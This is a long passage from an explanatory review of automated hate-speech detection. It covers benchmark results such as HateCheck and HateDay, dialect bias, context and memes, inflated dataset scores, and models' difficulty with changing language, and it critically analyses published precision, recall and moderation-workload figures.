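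GPT-3.5 is an old model, and some of this variation in its scores is justified. A joke about picking cotton is an attack on Black Americans because of slavery, but would puzzle a Norwegian. Ren and colleagues nearly eliminated the differences by instructing the model to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other. This makes the scores consistent, but they didn't test whether it makes them more accurate. For the joke about cotton, it would make them less accurate.

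### The cost in false positives

In the 2021 tests on Latent Hatred, training on the reworded tweets raised BERT's recall for implicit hate from 66% to 73%. Judging by the published precision and accuracy, it also raised the false-positive rate from about 15% to 20%. Many false positives were tweets that merely contained words such as "Jew" or "Black". Large language models show a similar trade-off. In a test on coded Chinese reviews, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of the coded reviews but lost precision.

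The community agents improved this trade-off. They caught 33 percentage points more of the hateful sentences than a plain question did, and flagged less than one point more of the harmless ones. Hate speech is rare, however, so even this system would flag mostly harmless posts. If all 10,000 hateful posts a day on the invented platform were implicit, and the system performed as it did on ToxiGen, it would catch 7,500 of them and flag about 310,000 harmless posts, or 41 for every hateful post it caught.

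Baden, in another chapter of the volume edited by Strippel and colleagues, doubts that more background knowledge can solve the problem, because the more material a system searches for hidden meanings, the more often a harmless post will match something by coincidence. The gains of 2026 suggest that this view was too pessimistic about posts with a single meaning that can be worked out, but it is more convincing for ambiguous posts. Baden's example is "Someday my friends and I will come visit", which could be a friend's plan, a fan's compliment or a threat. A human moderator couldn't tell which without knowing who wrote it and to whom.

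## Harmless uses of hateful words, and context outside the post

A classifier can flag counterspeech such as "My neighbour calls Muslims dirty and I'm ashamed of him" because it shares words with an attack. It can also flag a user who denies an insult, uses a slur that their own community has reclaimed, or simply mentions a group. The targets of hate speech write many such posts, so these false positives often silence the people the rule is meant to protect.

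### What HateCheck tests

An overall accuracy score can hide errors of this kind, so *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests each use of language separately. The researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that when people quote somebody to call them out, "that will get picked up by the system". From a list of 59 abilities that a classifier should have, the researchers chose 29 that they could test with short English texts. They left out anything that depends on a conversation or an image, as well as humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

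Eighteen of the tests use hateful sentences and 11 use harmless ones. Most sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which the researchers filled in with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Each harmless sentence differs as little as possible from a hateful one, so "I love immigrants" is matched with "I hate immigrants". Five people checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers discarded the sentence and all others from its template. This left 3,728 sentences.

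The table shows the share of sentences that each of four systems classified correctly. Two are BERT models, one fine-tuned on Davidson's 2017 dataset of tweets and the other on a collection of 100,000 tweets. The others are Google's Perspective and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool.

| | BERT (Davidson's tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
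| All harmless sentences | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Positive statement about a group | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100% |
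| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |

SiftNinja did well on harmless sentences mainly because it flagged so little. The other three systems rarely flagged swearing, but they flagged most denials of hate and most counterspeech. A platform's false-positive rates would be different, because most harmless posts contain no slurs or denials of threats.

All four systems flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. Perspective flagged 72% of the reclaimed slurs and 66% of the hateful ones, and SiftNinja flagged 82% and 50%. The comparison is rough because the suite has reclaimed slurs for only some of the groups. The results for individual slurs suggest that the training data was part of the cause. The BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets accepted 89% of the reclaimed uses of the n-word, while the one trained on the larger collection accepted none. The two models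 have the same architecture, so the difference must come from the tweets and their labels.

### How newer models do

Large language models now pass most of these tests. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four of them in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' balanced accuracy was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 69% for Perspective in 2020. HateCheck's sentences have been public since 2020, so some may have been in the models' training data, but that is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

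Much of the progress is recent. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three older language models, Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, misclassified between 77% and 94% of counterspeech that quotes hate, while MiniMax misclassified 16%. In its explanations for these errors, MiniMax identified the quotation but still counted the quoted phrase against the post, so it had applied the wrong rule rather than misunderstood the sentence.

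Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about what hate speech is. All four models were wrong about the same 26 sentences, and 24 of those, such as "You are human garbage", abuse an individual or a group that HateCheck's definition doesn't protect. A platform might remove these under another rule.

The models' tendency to miss hate speech about women is a more serious problem. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical sentences about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, only reduced the gap to 6.7 points, and that change could be due to chance. The BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets had a similar weakness in 2020. It correctly classified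 35% of the template sentences about women and about 70% of those about each other group.

Some websites use older models. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The services flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs and harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. They often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

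Performance also varies between languages and models. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the method to Southeast Asian languages. In one of these languages, OpenAI's o3 recognised 97% of direct threats, while a DeepSeek model recognised only 71%.

### Penalising a classifier for relying on group names

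One way to stop a classifier from treating a group's name as a sign of hate is to balance its training data, as ToxiGen does. Another is to change the loss function used to fine-tune BERT, as Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) did at the University of Southern California in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. USC Viterbi's *Human Moderators Can't Stop Online Hate Speech Alone* (2020) publicised their method in July 2020, while platforms were still short of moderators.

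The method first measures how much a group's name contributes to the verdict. Let s(x) be the network's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate" on post x. The importance of a word w is the average drop in this score when the program blanks the word out:

φ(w) = E[s(x) − s(x without w)]

E is the average over versions of the post in which a language model has replaced the words next to w. For "My Muslim neighbour baked us a cake", the program would try other words around "Muslim" and compare the scores with and without "Muslim". If the word raises the score by 2 on average, φ is 2.

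Fine-tuning then minimises this loss:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary classification error. The sum covers every word in the post that is on a list of 25 group names, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the network gives the post about the cake a 40% probability of being hateful, L′ is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With α at 0.1 and φ at 2, the penalty is 0.1 × 2², or 0.4, which brings the loss to 0.91. If training reduces φ to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.025.

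Because φ averages over many different neighbouring words, it mostly measures what "Muslim" contributes by itself. The network can therefore still use the name in combination with other words, so "Muslims are dirty" can keep a high score.

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and tested it on 1,586 others. They also ran it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the group names, and counted every flagged article as a false positive. They compared the penalty with deleting the names from all posts.

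| Trained on Gab | Precision | Recall | F1 | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 69.9% | 66.8% | 0.68 | 22.2% |
| Group names deleted | 67.6% | 60.1% | 0.63 | 10.2% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 0.70 | 16.8% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 64.3% | 69.4% | 0.67 | 9.9% |

The stronger penalty more than halved the false positives among the articles but lowered precision on Gab by nearly six points. Deleting the names reduced false positives by almost as much, but recall was nine points lower than with the penalty, presumably because many attacks are hard to recognise without their target. The weaker penalty improved every figure, but only by about as much as results ordinarily vary between training runs. When the researchers trained on posts from the Stormfront forum instead, fewer articles were wrongly flagged to begin with. The stronger penalty cut the share of flagged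 articles from 7.7% to 4.6% and left F1 almost unchanged.

This is good evidence that a classifier can depend less on group names without missing more hate speech. But news articles are written very differently from social media posts, and flagging a tenth of them would still be too much to allow removal without review. The method also works only for names that someone has listed.

The university's announcement described the classifier as using "context as well as content". That context was the wording around the group's name, and the classifier received no information about who wrote the post or what the post was replying to.

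### Who is speaking

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The same sentence may be friendly from a member and hateful from an outsider. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur or a sexist slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post.

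The researchers measured agreement with these judgements by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a system and the community agree on 60% of posts and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.2. Across the three slurs together, κ ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. The community judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

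These results are weaker evidence about current software than they seem. The models, which include GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, are old. More importantly, the community members had to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt only described the task to the models. Some of the disagreement may therefore have arisen because the models lacked this information, as live software often does, rather than because they misread the posts.

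Definitions can't supply context from outside the post. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the scores it gave to derogatory posts fell along with those it gave to reclaimed ones, so it had mostly become more lenient.

The speaker's identity also matters when a post contains no slur. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. Speakers of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, understand the second sentence as harmless.

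Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on Davidson's tweets and used a program to estimate tweets' dialect from their words. The classifier labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. On a separate collection of tweets, it labelled 38.7% of those in African American English as offensive, and 18.5% of the others. When the researchers instead grouped users by self-reported race, the gap narrowed to 20.0% against 13.5%.

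This is strong evidence of bias in judging offensiveness, but the results for hate speech are mixed. The same classifier wrongly labelled 0.8% of tweets in African American English as hate speech, compared with 3.8% for the other dialect. A classifier trained on the collection of 100,000 tweets showed the opposite pattern, with 1.7% for African American English and 0.8% for the other dialect. A platform that permits swearing but forbids hate speech might therefore see less bias than the offensiveness figures suggest. However, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all the classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates.

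Some of the bias comes from the people who label the tweets. Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, they answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% when the workers saw the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were instructed to consider the author's likely race. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a later study in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

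*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training to discourage a network from encoding whether a post is in African American English while it learns to detect toxic posts. This substantially lowered the false-positive rate for the dialect with little effect on detection.

Even so, the bias persists in widely used software. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found it in most of the tools tested. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, reports that toxic-bert, a popular encoder, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. But a ratio of averages doesn't show how many more posts would cross a platform's threshold, particularly if most scores are low.

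The evidence for large language models is less direct. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The reward models were four percentage points less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English, and they often favoured mainstream English. A language model trained with such scores could pick up the same preference, but the study did not test moderation.

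### What the post is answering

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) tested how often seeing the previous comment changes people's judgment of a reply. Two separate groups of workers judged 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion.

Workers who saw the context and workers who didn't disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were judged toxic only with context and four only without it. Those nine were more than half of the 16 comments that workers with context judged toxic. The numbers are very small, though, and some of the differences probably arose because different people judged the comments with and without context.

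The researchers then tested whether giving software the previous comment helps it detect toxicity. They collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them judged in context, and trained several classifiers with and without access to the previous comment. None improved significantly. Perspective's AUC, for example, rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when it received both comments, but that could have been chance. Only 1.5% of the comments judged in context were toxic, so each test set of 2,000 contained about 30 toxic comments. With so few, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

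On Twitter, context had a larger effect, mostly in the opposite direction, making tweets seem less abusive. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, took 8,018 tweets that had at least one earlier tweet in their thread. Workers labelled them with the earlier tweets in view, and about three months later workers from the same pool labelled them without. They judged 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive on their own but only 800 (10%) in context. If a moderator had seen only single tweets and judged them as these workers did, at most 54% of the tweets they flagged would have been abusive in context.

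Swearing accounts for much of the difference. In one thread, a user jokes about making an angry phone call, and a friend plays along by swearing and pretending to hang up. Read alone, the friend's tweet looks hostile. The correlation between profanity and the label "abusive" was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. Friends on Twitter may swear at each other more than Wikipedia's editors do, which could explain why the two studies found opposite results. Many of the original tweets, especially abusive ones, had also disappeared by the time Menini and colleagues retrieved the threads, so the sample may contain too few clear attacks.

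BERT reached a macro F1 of 0.89 when it was trained and tested on labels for single tweets. When it also received the earlier tweets and had to predict labels given in context, it scored about 0.76 and found only about half of the abusive tweets. The gap remained when the researchers gave both versions the same number of abusive examples. BERT's high score in the first test therefore depended heavily on profanity, which predicts labels much less accurately when people have read the conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether the earlier tweets helped BERT, because the researchers did not test BERT on the in-context labels without those tweets.

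### Text and image together

The words in a hateful meme may be harmless by themselves. For example, the caption "The vermin have arrived" is hateful over a photo of a Muslim family but harmless over a photo of rats. The family's photo is also harmless with the caption "The new neighbours have arrived". A program that analyses only the text can't distinguish the hateful meme from the one with rats, and a program that analyses only the image can't distinguish it from the one about neighbours.

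*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook competition built around harmless counterparts to hateful memes, called "benign confounders", so that only software that combined text and image could do well. The best existing models performed poorly compared with people.

The competition, with more than 10,000 memes and 3,173 participants, produced better systems. Velioglu and Rose (2020), in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, came third by combining several versions of VisualBERT, an encoder that processes words and images together. Their system had an AUC of 0.81 and classified 76.5% of the memes correctly. Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, came fourth with almost the same AUC. To discourage their models from relying on the text or the image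 alone, they showed them the contrasting examples more often during training.

With an accuracy of 76.5%, one of the best systems of 2020 misclassified nearly a quarter of the memes. The organisers had deliberately made the memes difficult, so the system would probably have made fewer mistakes on the ordinary images that people post. But it was far from able to replace a moderator for memes that depend on the combination of text and image.

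## Why test scores do not carry over to live platforms

The memes in Facebook's competition were deliberately harder to classify than most of what people post. But collections of hateful text usually make a classifier seem more accurate than it would be on a live platform, mainly because of how researchers find the hateful examples.

### How researchers collect hate speech

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find hate speech. At the prevalence of 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter, people would have to read about 345 tweets on average to find a hateful one. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) report in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that every existing social media dataset of hateful or offensive posts had relied on a shortcut, most commonly searching for particular words or collecting posts from users likely to be hateful.

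These shortcuts can work very well. *Hate Lingo* (2018) selected tweets with explicit phrases from the Hatebase word list, and people judged 95.6% of a sample hateful. A program that flagged every tweet in that sample would have 95.6% precision.

Adding hateful posts to a test set inflates the precision of real classifiers too, because precision depends on prevalence, the share of posts that are hateful. A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 89% if a third of the test posts are hateful, but 4% at Twitter's prevalence.

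*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) reports a test in which a classifier flagged 8,056 of a million German newspaper sentences as hate speech. People checked 3,227 of these, starting with the ones the classifier was most confident about, and labelled 87 as hateful. An expert disagreed with 40 of those labels, which left 47 hateful sentences, or 1.5% of those checked. Newspapers are an extreme case because they print almost no hate speech, but most posts on platforms are harmless too.

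Keyword searches inflate recall. If researchers collect only posts that contain listed words, they can't measure how many other hateful posts the classifier misses. Suppose half of a platform's hate speech contains a listed word, and the classifier catches 80% of that half and 20% of the rest. Its recall is 80% in the test but 50% on the platform.

Keyword searches also make the harmless posts in a test harder to classify, because a harmless post that contains a slur is easier to mistake for hate speech than an ordinary post. A classifier's false-positive rate may therefore be lower on a platform than in the test, but this seldom offsets the precision lost because hate speech is rarer there.

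### Two authors and two thirds of the hate

A dataset can also contain posts by too few authors. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) reproduced the results of two neural networks from 2017 and 2018 that had reached an F1 of 0.93 or more on a popular dataset of sexist and racist tweets. They found a mistake in each result.

The first network had learned its word vectors from all the labelled tweets, including those in the test set. When Arango and colleagues corrected this, its macro F1 fell by 20 points, to 0.73. The second network's developers had expanded the data to three copies of each hateful tweet before splitting it into training and test sets. If 15% of the copies go into the test set at random, each has a 98% chance of matching one in the training set, so the network can score well by memorizing tweets. Without this overlap,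 its macro F1 fell by 15 points, to 0.80.

Even the corrected scores were misleading, because two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and the other wrote 96% of the racist ones. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that merely recognised these two users would reach an F1 of 0.87. When they put all of each user's tweets in either the training set or the test set, the networks caught only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets.

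The two networks caught about 13% of the hateful tweets in another dataset, which contained 9,000 tweets collected for a competition on hate against immigrants and women. Both networks had a macro F1 of 0.47.

Arango and colleagues tried to fix the training data by limiting each author to 250 tweets per class and adding the hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. On the competition tweets, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 for one network and 0.62 for the other. But a program that flagged every tweet would score 0.59, because 42% of them were hateful. The retrained networks flagged roughly 60% and 76% of the tweets, so they caught more hate largely by flagging more tweets overall. Macro F1, which also counts the harmless class, rose only to 0.52 and 0.54.

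Later models also lose accuracy when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another. Yin and Zubiaga cite drops of more than 30 points of macro F1 for older neural networks and between 2 and 30 points for BERT. BERT did well when researchers had built both datasets with similar search terms, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognize those terms.

Some of these drops occur because the datasets define hate speech differently. The guidelines for the dataset with two dominant authors counted any use of a racist or sexist slur as hate speech, while under Davidson's guidelines no word was enough by itself. A classifier that learned the first rule perfectly would therefore fail a test based on the second.

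Larger models have not removed the problem. Nge and colleagues compared six models, including gpt-oss-20b, a large language model from OpenAI. The models' macro F1 scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.49 on one dataset and from 0.84 to 0.91 on another. Scores varied about five times as much between these datasets as between models.

### One day on Twitter

The obvious remedy is to test classifiers on a random sample, though this is expensive. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested them on tweets from the 24 hours beginning on 21 September 2022, when users posted about 375 million. The sample contained 240,000 original tweets, with 20,000 drawn at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

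Three of the 36 labellers marked each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral, and the majority decided. The labellers had first practised on older datasets until they agreed well enough. All three gave the same label to 93.4% of the tweets, though high agreement is less meaningful when nearly all tweets are harmless. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

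The researchers measured classifiers by average precision. To calculate it, the tweets are ranked from highest to lowest score. For each hateful tweet, precision is the share of tweets ranked at or above it that are hateful, and average precision is the mean of these shares. If the hateful tweets rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and average precision is 60%. A random order would give a figure close to the prevalence of hateful tweets.

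Google's Perspective was the best system in most cases. The table shows its average precision on existing research datasets and on HateDay. The last column comes from the larger sample of the same day's tweets that Tonneau and colleagues published in 2026.

| | Labelled posts in public datasets | Research datasets | HateDay | 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18,071 | 40.1% | 37.7% | 31% |
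| Spanish | 34,811 | 50.9% | 34.1% | 28% |
| German | 60,680 | 53.6% | 18.8% | 12% |
| Portuguese | 43,222 | 30.9% | 14.5% | 21% |
| Indonesian | 14,306 | 65.5% | 11.1% | 8% |
| Arabic | 464,260 | 18.7% | 10.2% | 8% |
| English | 590,142 | 58.9% | 10.1% | 11% |
| Turkish | 115,408 | 31.4% | 6.5% | 2% |

Perspective scored between 90% and 97% on HateCheck, the suite of short test sentences, in the six languages the suite covers. These scores are a very poor guide to how it performs on Twitter.

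Part of the gap arises because average precision falls when hate is rarer, even if the classifier makes the same errors. The 10.1% for English is about 25 times what a random order would achieve. These figures mean that a platform couldn't let Perspective remove posts unchecked, but not that it is useless or far worse at detecting hate in tweets than in research datasets. The best classifier had no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50% in any language or country.

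HateDay counts attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, but few platforms or classifiers do. These attacks made up as much as 66% of the hate in German. This difference in definition does not seem to explain the low scores in most languages. The labellers of the 2026 sample followed Twitter's own rule and did not count political groups, and the scores were similar or lower in every language except Portuguese and English.

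Offensive tweets cause many of the errors. They outnumbered hateful tweets by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese, and made up about a third of the 50 top-ranked tweets. Tonneau and colleagues also found tweets that quoted hate speech, and replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation. Among the hateful tweets that classifiers ranked too low, attacks on women and political groups were unusually common, as were tweets that labellers had disagreed on.

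Moderators would have to make up for this. The share of tweets they must review follows from the precision formula:

share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

Tonneau and colleagues estimated that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets. For English, 10% is 5.1 million tweets a day. If each moderator reviewed 500 a day, this would take 10,200 moderators, while Twitter employed 1,500 for all its moderation in 2020. If 0.4% of English tweets are hateful and the moderators find 80% of them, only about one in 31 tweets they read will be hateful. Reviewing 1% of tweets would catch between 20% and 40% of the hateful ones in most languages. The 2026 simulation found that reviewing widely seen tweets first greatly reduces the amount of reviewing needed to lower exposure.

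HateDay covers only text from one day on one platform, and some of its samples contain very little hate (31 hateful tweets in Kenya's case). Platforms' private classifiers can also use a person's earlier posts and the surrounding conversation, so they may do better than those tested on HateDay.

There is a little evidence on what Twitter achieved with its own tools. When Tonneau and colleagues checked the larger sample five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including those that users had deleted themselves. Hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than harmless ones, depending on what the researchers controlled for, while the difference for scams was 29 points. Twitter may have failed to detect the hate or chosen not to act on it, and it is impossible to tell which from removal figures. Nor are those figures evidence that its private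 classifiers had solved the problem.

The tests of large language models are less conclusive. HateDay included two small ones, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with eight billion parameters, and both did worse than Perspective in every language. But HateDay asked each model the same yes-or-no question three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as its score. With only four possible scores, a model can't rank 20,000 tweets finely, so average precision puts it at a disadvantage.

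GPT-5.1's low precision on the 2026 sample may be partly due to its prompt. The model was told to count "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group", while the labellers looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence.

### New words in a pandemic

Even a perfect sample goes out of date. In early 2020, people began to blame Asians for the coronavirus with expressions such as "kung flu" that hardly anyone had used before. A classifier based on word counts has no weight for a phrase missing from its training data. A contextual encoder can use the surrounding words, which is enough if they are openly hostile but not if the new expression is the only insult.

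Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, found no existing training data for this kind of prejudice, so they built their own dataset. They used 14 hashtags, including #wuhan and #chinavirus, to collect tweets from January to mid-March 2020, then sampled 10,000 at random and another 10,000 that contained one of 97 hashtags hostile to East Asia.

Twenty-six trained people took three weeks to label the tweets, and two experts then settled the 22% on which the labellers disagreed. The result appeared in May, about two months after the platforms sent their moderators home. A platform that wanted to update its classifier for the pandemic would have needed similar labour when it was short of people.

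The labellers judged 19.5% of the tweets hostile and 7.2% merely critical, and the resulting classifier reached an F1 of 0.83. To keep the classifier from simply learning the hashtags, Vidgen and colleagues replaced the 1,000 most common ones with neutral markers, so that #wuhanflu, for example, became a marker for "East Asia and virus". But all the tweets came from a hashtag search, so the F1 score does not measure how well the classifier detects hostile tweets that used none of the searched hashtags.

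The dataset's definition of hostility also doesn't match Meta's rule for Facebook. The definition covers hostility towards governments and parties, so "It's just like the CCP to hide information" counts as hostile. Meta's rule protects people, and the Chinese Communist Party is an institution. A platform therefore can't adopt a dataset that others made in an emergency without adapting it.

*Racism is a Virus* (He, Ziems and colleagues, 2020) used 42 search terms, including #KungFlu, #CCPVirus and the counterspeech hashtag #RacismIsAVirus, to collect 206 million tweets from January 2020 to March 2021. Hateful tweets spiked between 16 and 19 March 2020, just as Twitter was sending its moderators home. The pandemic probably caused both, but the timing meant that new hate speech arrived when the fewest people were available to label it.

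Two students labelled 3,255 of the tweets and agreed on 68%. The researchers discarded the rest, which removes the hardest cases and makes any classifier look better. A network that received only counts of the search terms found hateful tweets with a recall of 0.2% and a precision of 10%. BERT, fine-tuned on the same tweets, had a recall of 76% and a precision of 77%.

BERT's result is strong evidence that recognising the new words is not enough to detect hate speech. People used #RacismIsAVirus to attack racism and #wuhanvirus to share news, and many hateful tweets contained no hateful hashtag. The result also gives a fair picture of what a contextual encoder can do with about 2,300 labelled examples, 19% of which were hateful. But BERT classed only 0.6% of all 206 million tweets as hate, and its precision on that full set could be very different.

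Neither experiment shows how a classifier trained before the pandemic would have done. Nghiem and Morstatter (2021) come closer in *Stop Asian Hate!*, which found that anti-Asian hate speech from the pandemic "often eludes established approaches" and that these approaches missed some of it systematically. Their own model, trained on newly labelled tweets, improved macro F1 by up to 8.8% over a strong baseline. These results support the suspicion that older classifiers did badly in 2020, but they don't measure how much hate speech Facebook or Twitter missed.

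Users also change their language to evade filters, for example by respelling offensive words. Yin and Zubiaga cite a comparison of several models in which rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the missed posts from Wikipedia and 43% of those from Twitter. Encoders that split words into pieces handle odd spellings better, but they learned those pieces mostly from standard English.

### Do language models age?

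Large language models can also fail to keep up with changes in language, even though they are trained on far more recent text. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o did best, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022. Most of the other models also got worse at detecting hate, and the paper suggests that models rely too much on older meanings. "Gammon", for instance, used to mean only ham and is now also a political insult in Britain.

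Much of the decline has a simpler explanation, which is that hateful posts became rarer, and this lowers F1 by itself. One of the 20 models never flagged anything, so its scores can be used to calculate the share of hateful posts in each year, which fell from about half in 2017 to 29% in 2022. GPT-4o's published scores imply that it did not become worse at finding hate, since it caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years. It did deteriorate somewhat, because its false-positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%.

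In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word of the same meaning. The classifications should have stayed the same, but GPT-4o changed 9.4% of them and Perspective changed 2.9%. Six of the 20 models changed more than 10%. A fairer test would also have swapped in ordinary synonyms, since some models may change their classifications after any change of wording.

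Models that did well on four standard benchmarks, including HateCheck and Latent Hatred, did not generally do better in these two experiments. Most of the correlations were slightly negative, but all were compatible with zero. With 20 models tested, the safest reading is that a high rank on a fixed benchmark is little help to a platform in predicting how a model will handle changing language.

### Languages with fewer labelled posts

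English has far more labelled hate speech than most languages, and many have none. A classifier trained on few examples tends to learn only the most obvious words. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a test in which local experts checked such a classifier on live Facebook posts. Like a word list, it flagged harmless posts that contained words common in hate speech and missed hateful posts without them.

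In HateDay, the best classifiers had an average precision of 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Tonneau and colleagues found that performance depended more on whether research datasets covered the groups that people actually attack in a language or country than on the number of labelled posts. Performance had a correlation of 0.76 with this coverage and −0.47 with the number of labelled posts, though the second correlation could have been chance. The amount of labelled data does not explain the differences between languages, since French has about 3% as many labelled posts as English but almost four times the score.

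Labels may still matter despite this result. The best classifier was usually Perspective, which Google trained on its own data, so counts of public datasets are a poor guide to its training data. HateDay also includes only languages with at least one public dataset, and twelve samples are few for a correlation.

Training on local labels can make a classifier more precise. In Nigeria, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. Some of that advantage may come from the labelling, because several of the same researchers had built the Nigerian classifier with a similar definition of hate speech. Still, both classifiers were dealing largely with English. If training on American or British English carries over so poorly to Nigeria, it will probably not carry over well to another language.

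Transfer from other languages can help, as results from the encoder XLM-R showed on a task other than hate speech. Perspective did not officially support Turkish, so it presumably relied on what it had learned from other languages. It still outscored the weak classifier built for Turkish, by 6.5% to 1.9% on the Turkish tweets. Even so, moderators reviewing 10% of those tweets would have found only 40% of the hate.

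Recent results for large language models depend heavily on the test. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.87 in English and 0.85 in Spanish for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which received a few examples in its prompt. English and Spanish are among the best-resourced languages, and the researchers used balanced datasets, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model would perform on a live platform or in a language such as Burmese.

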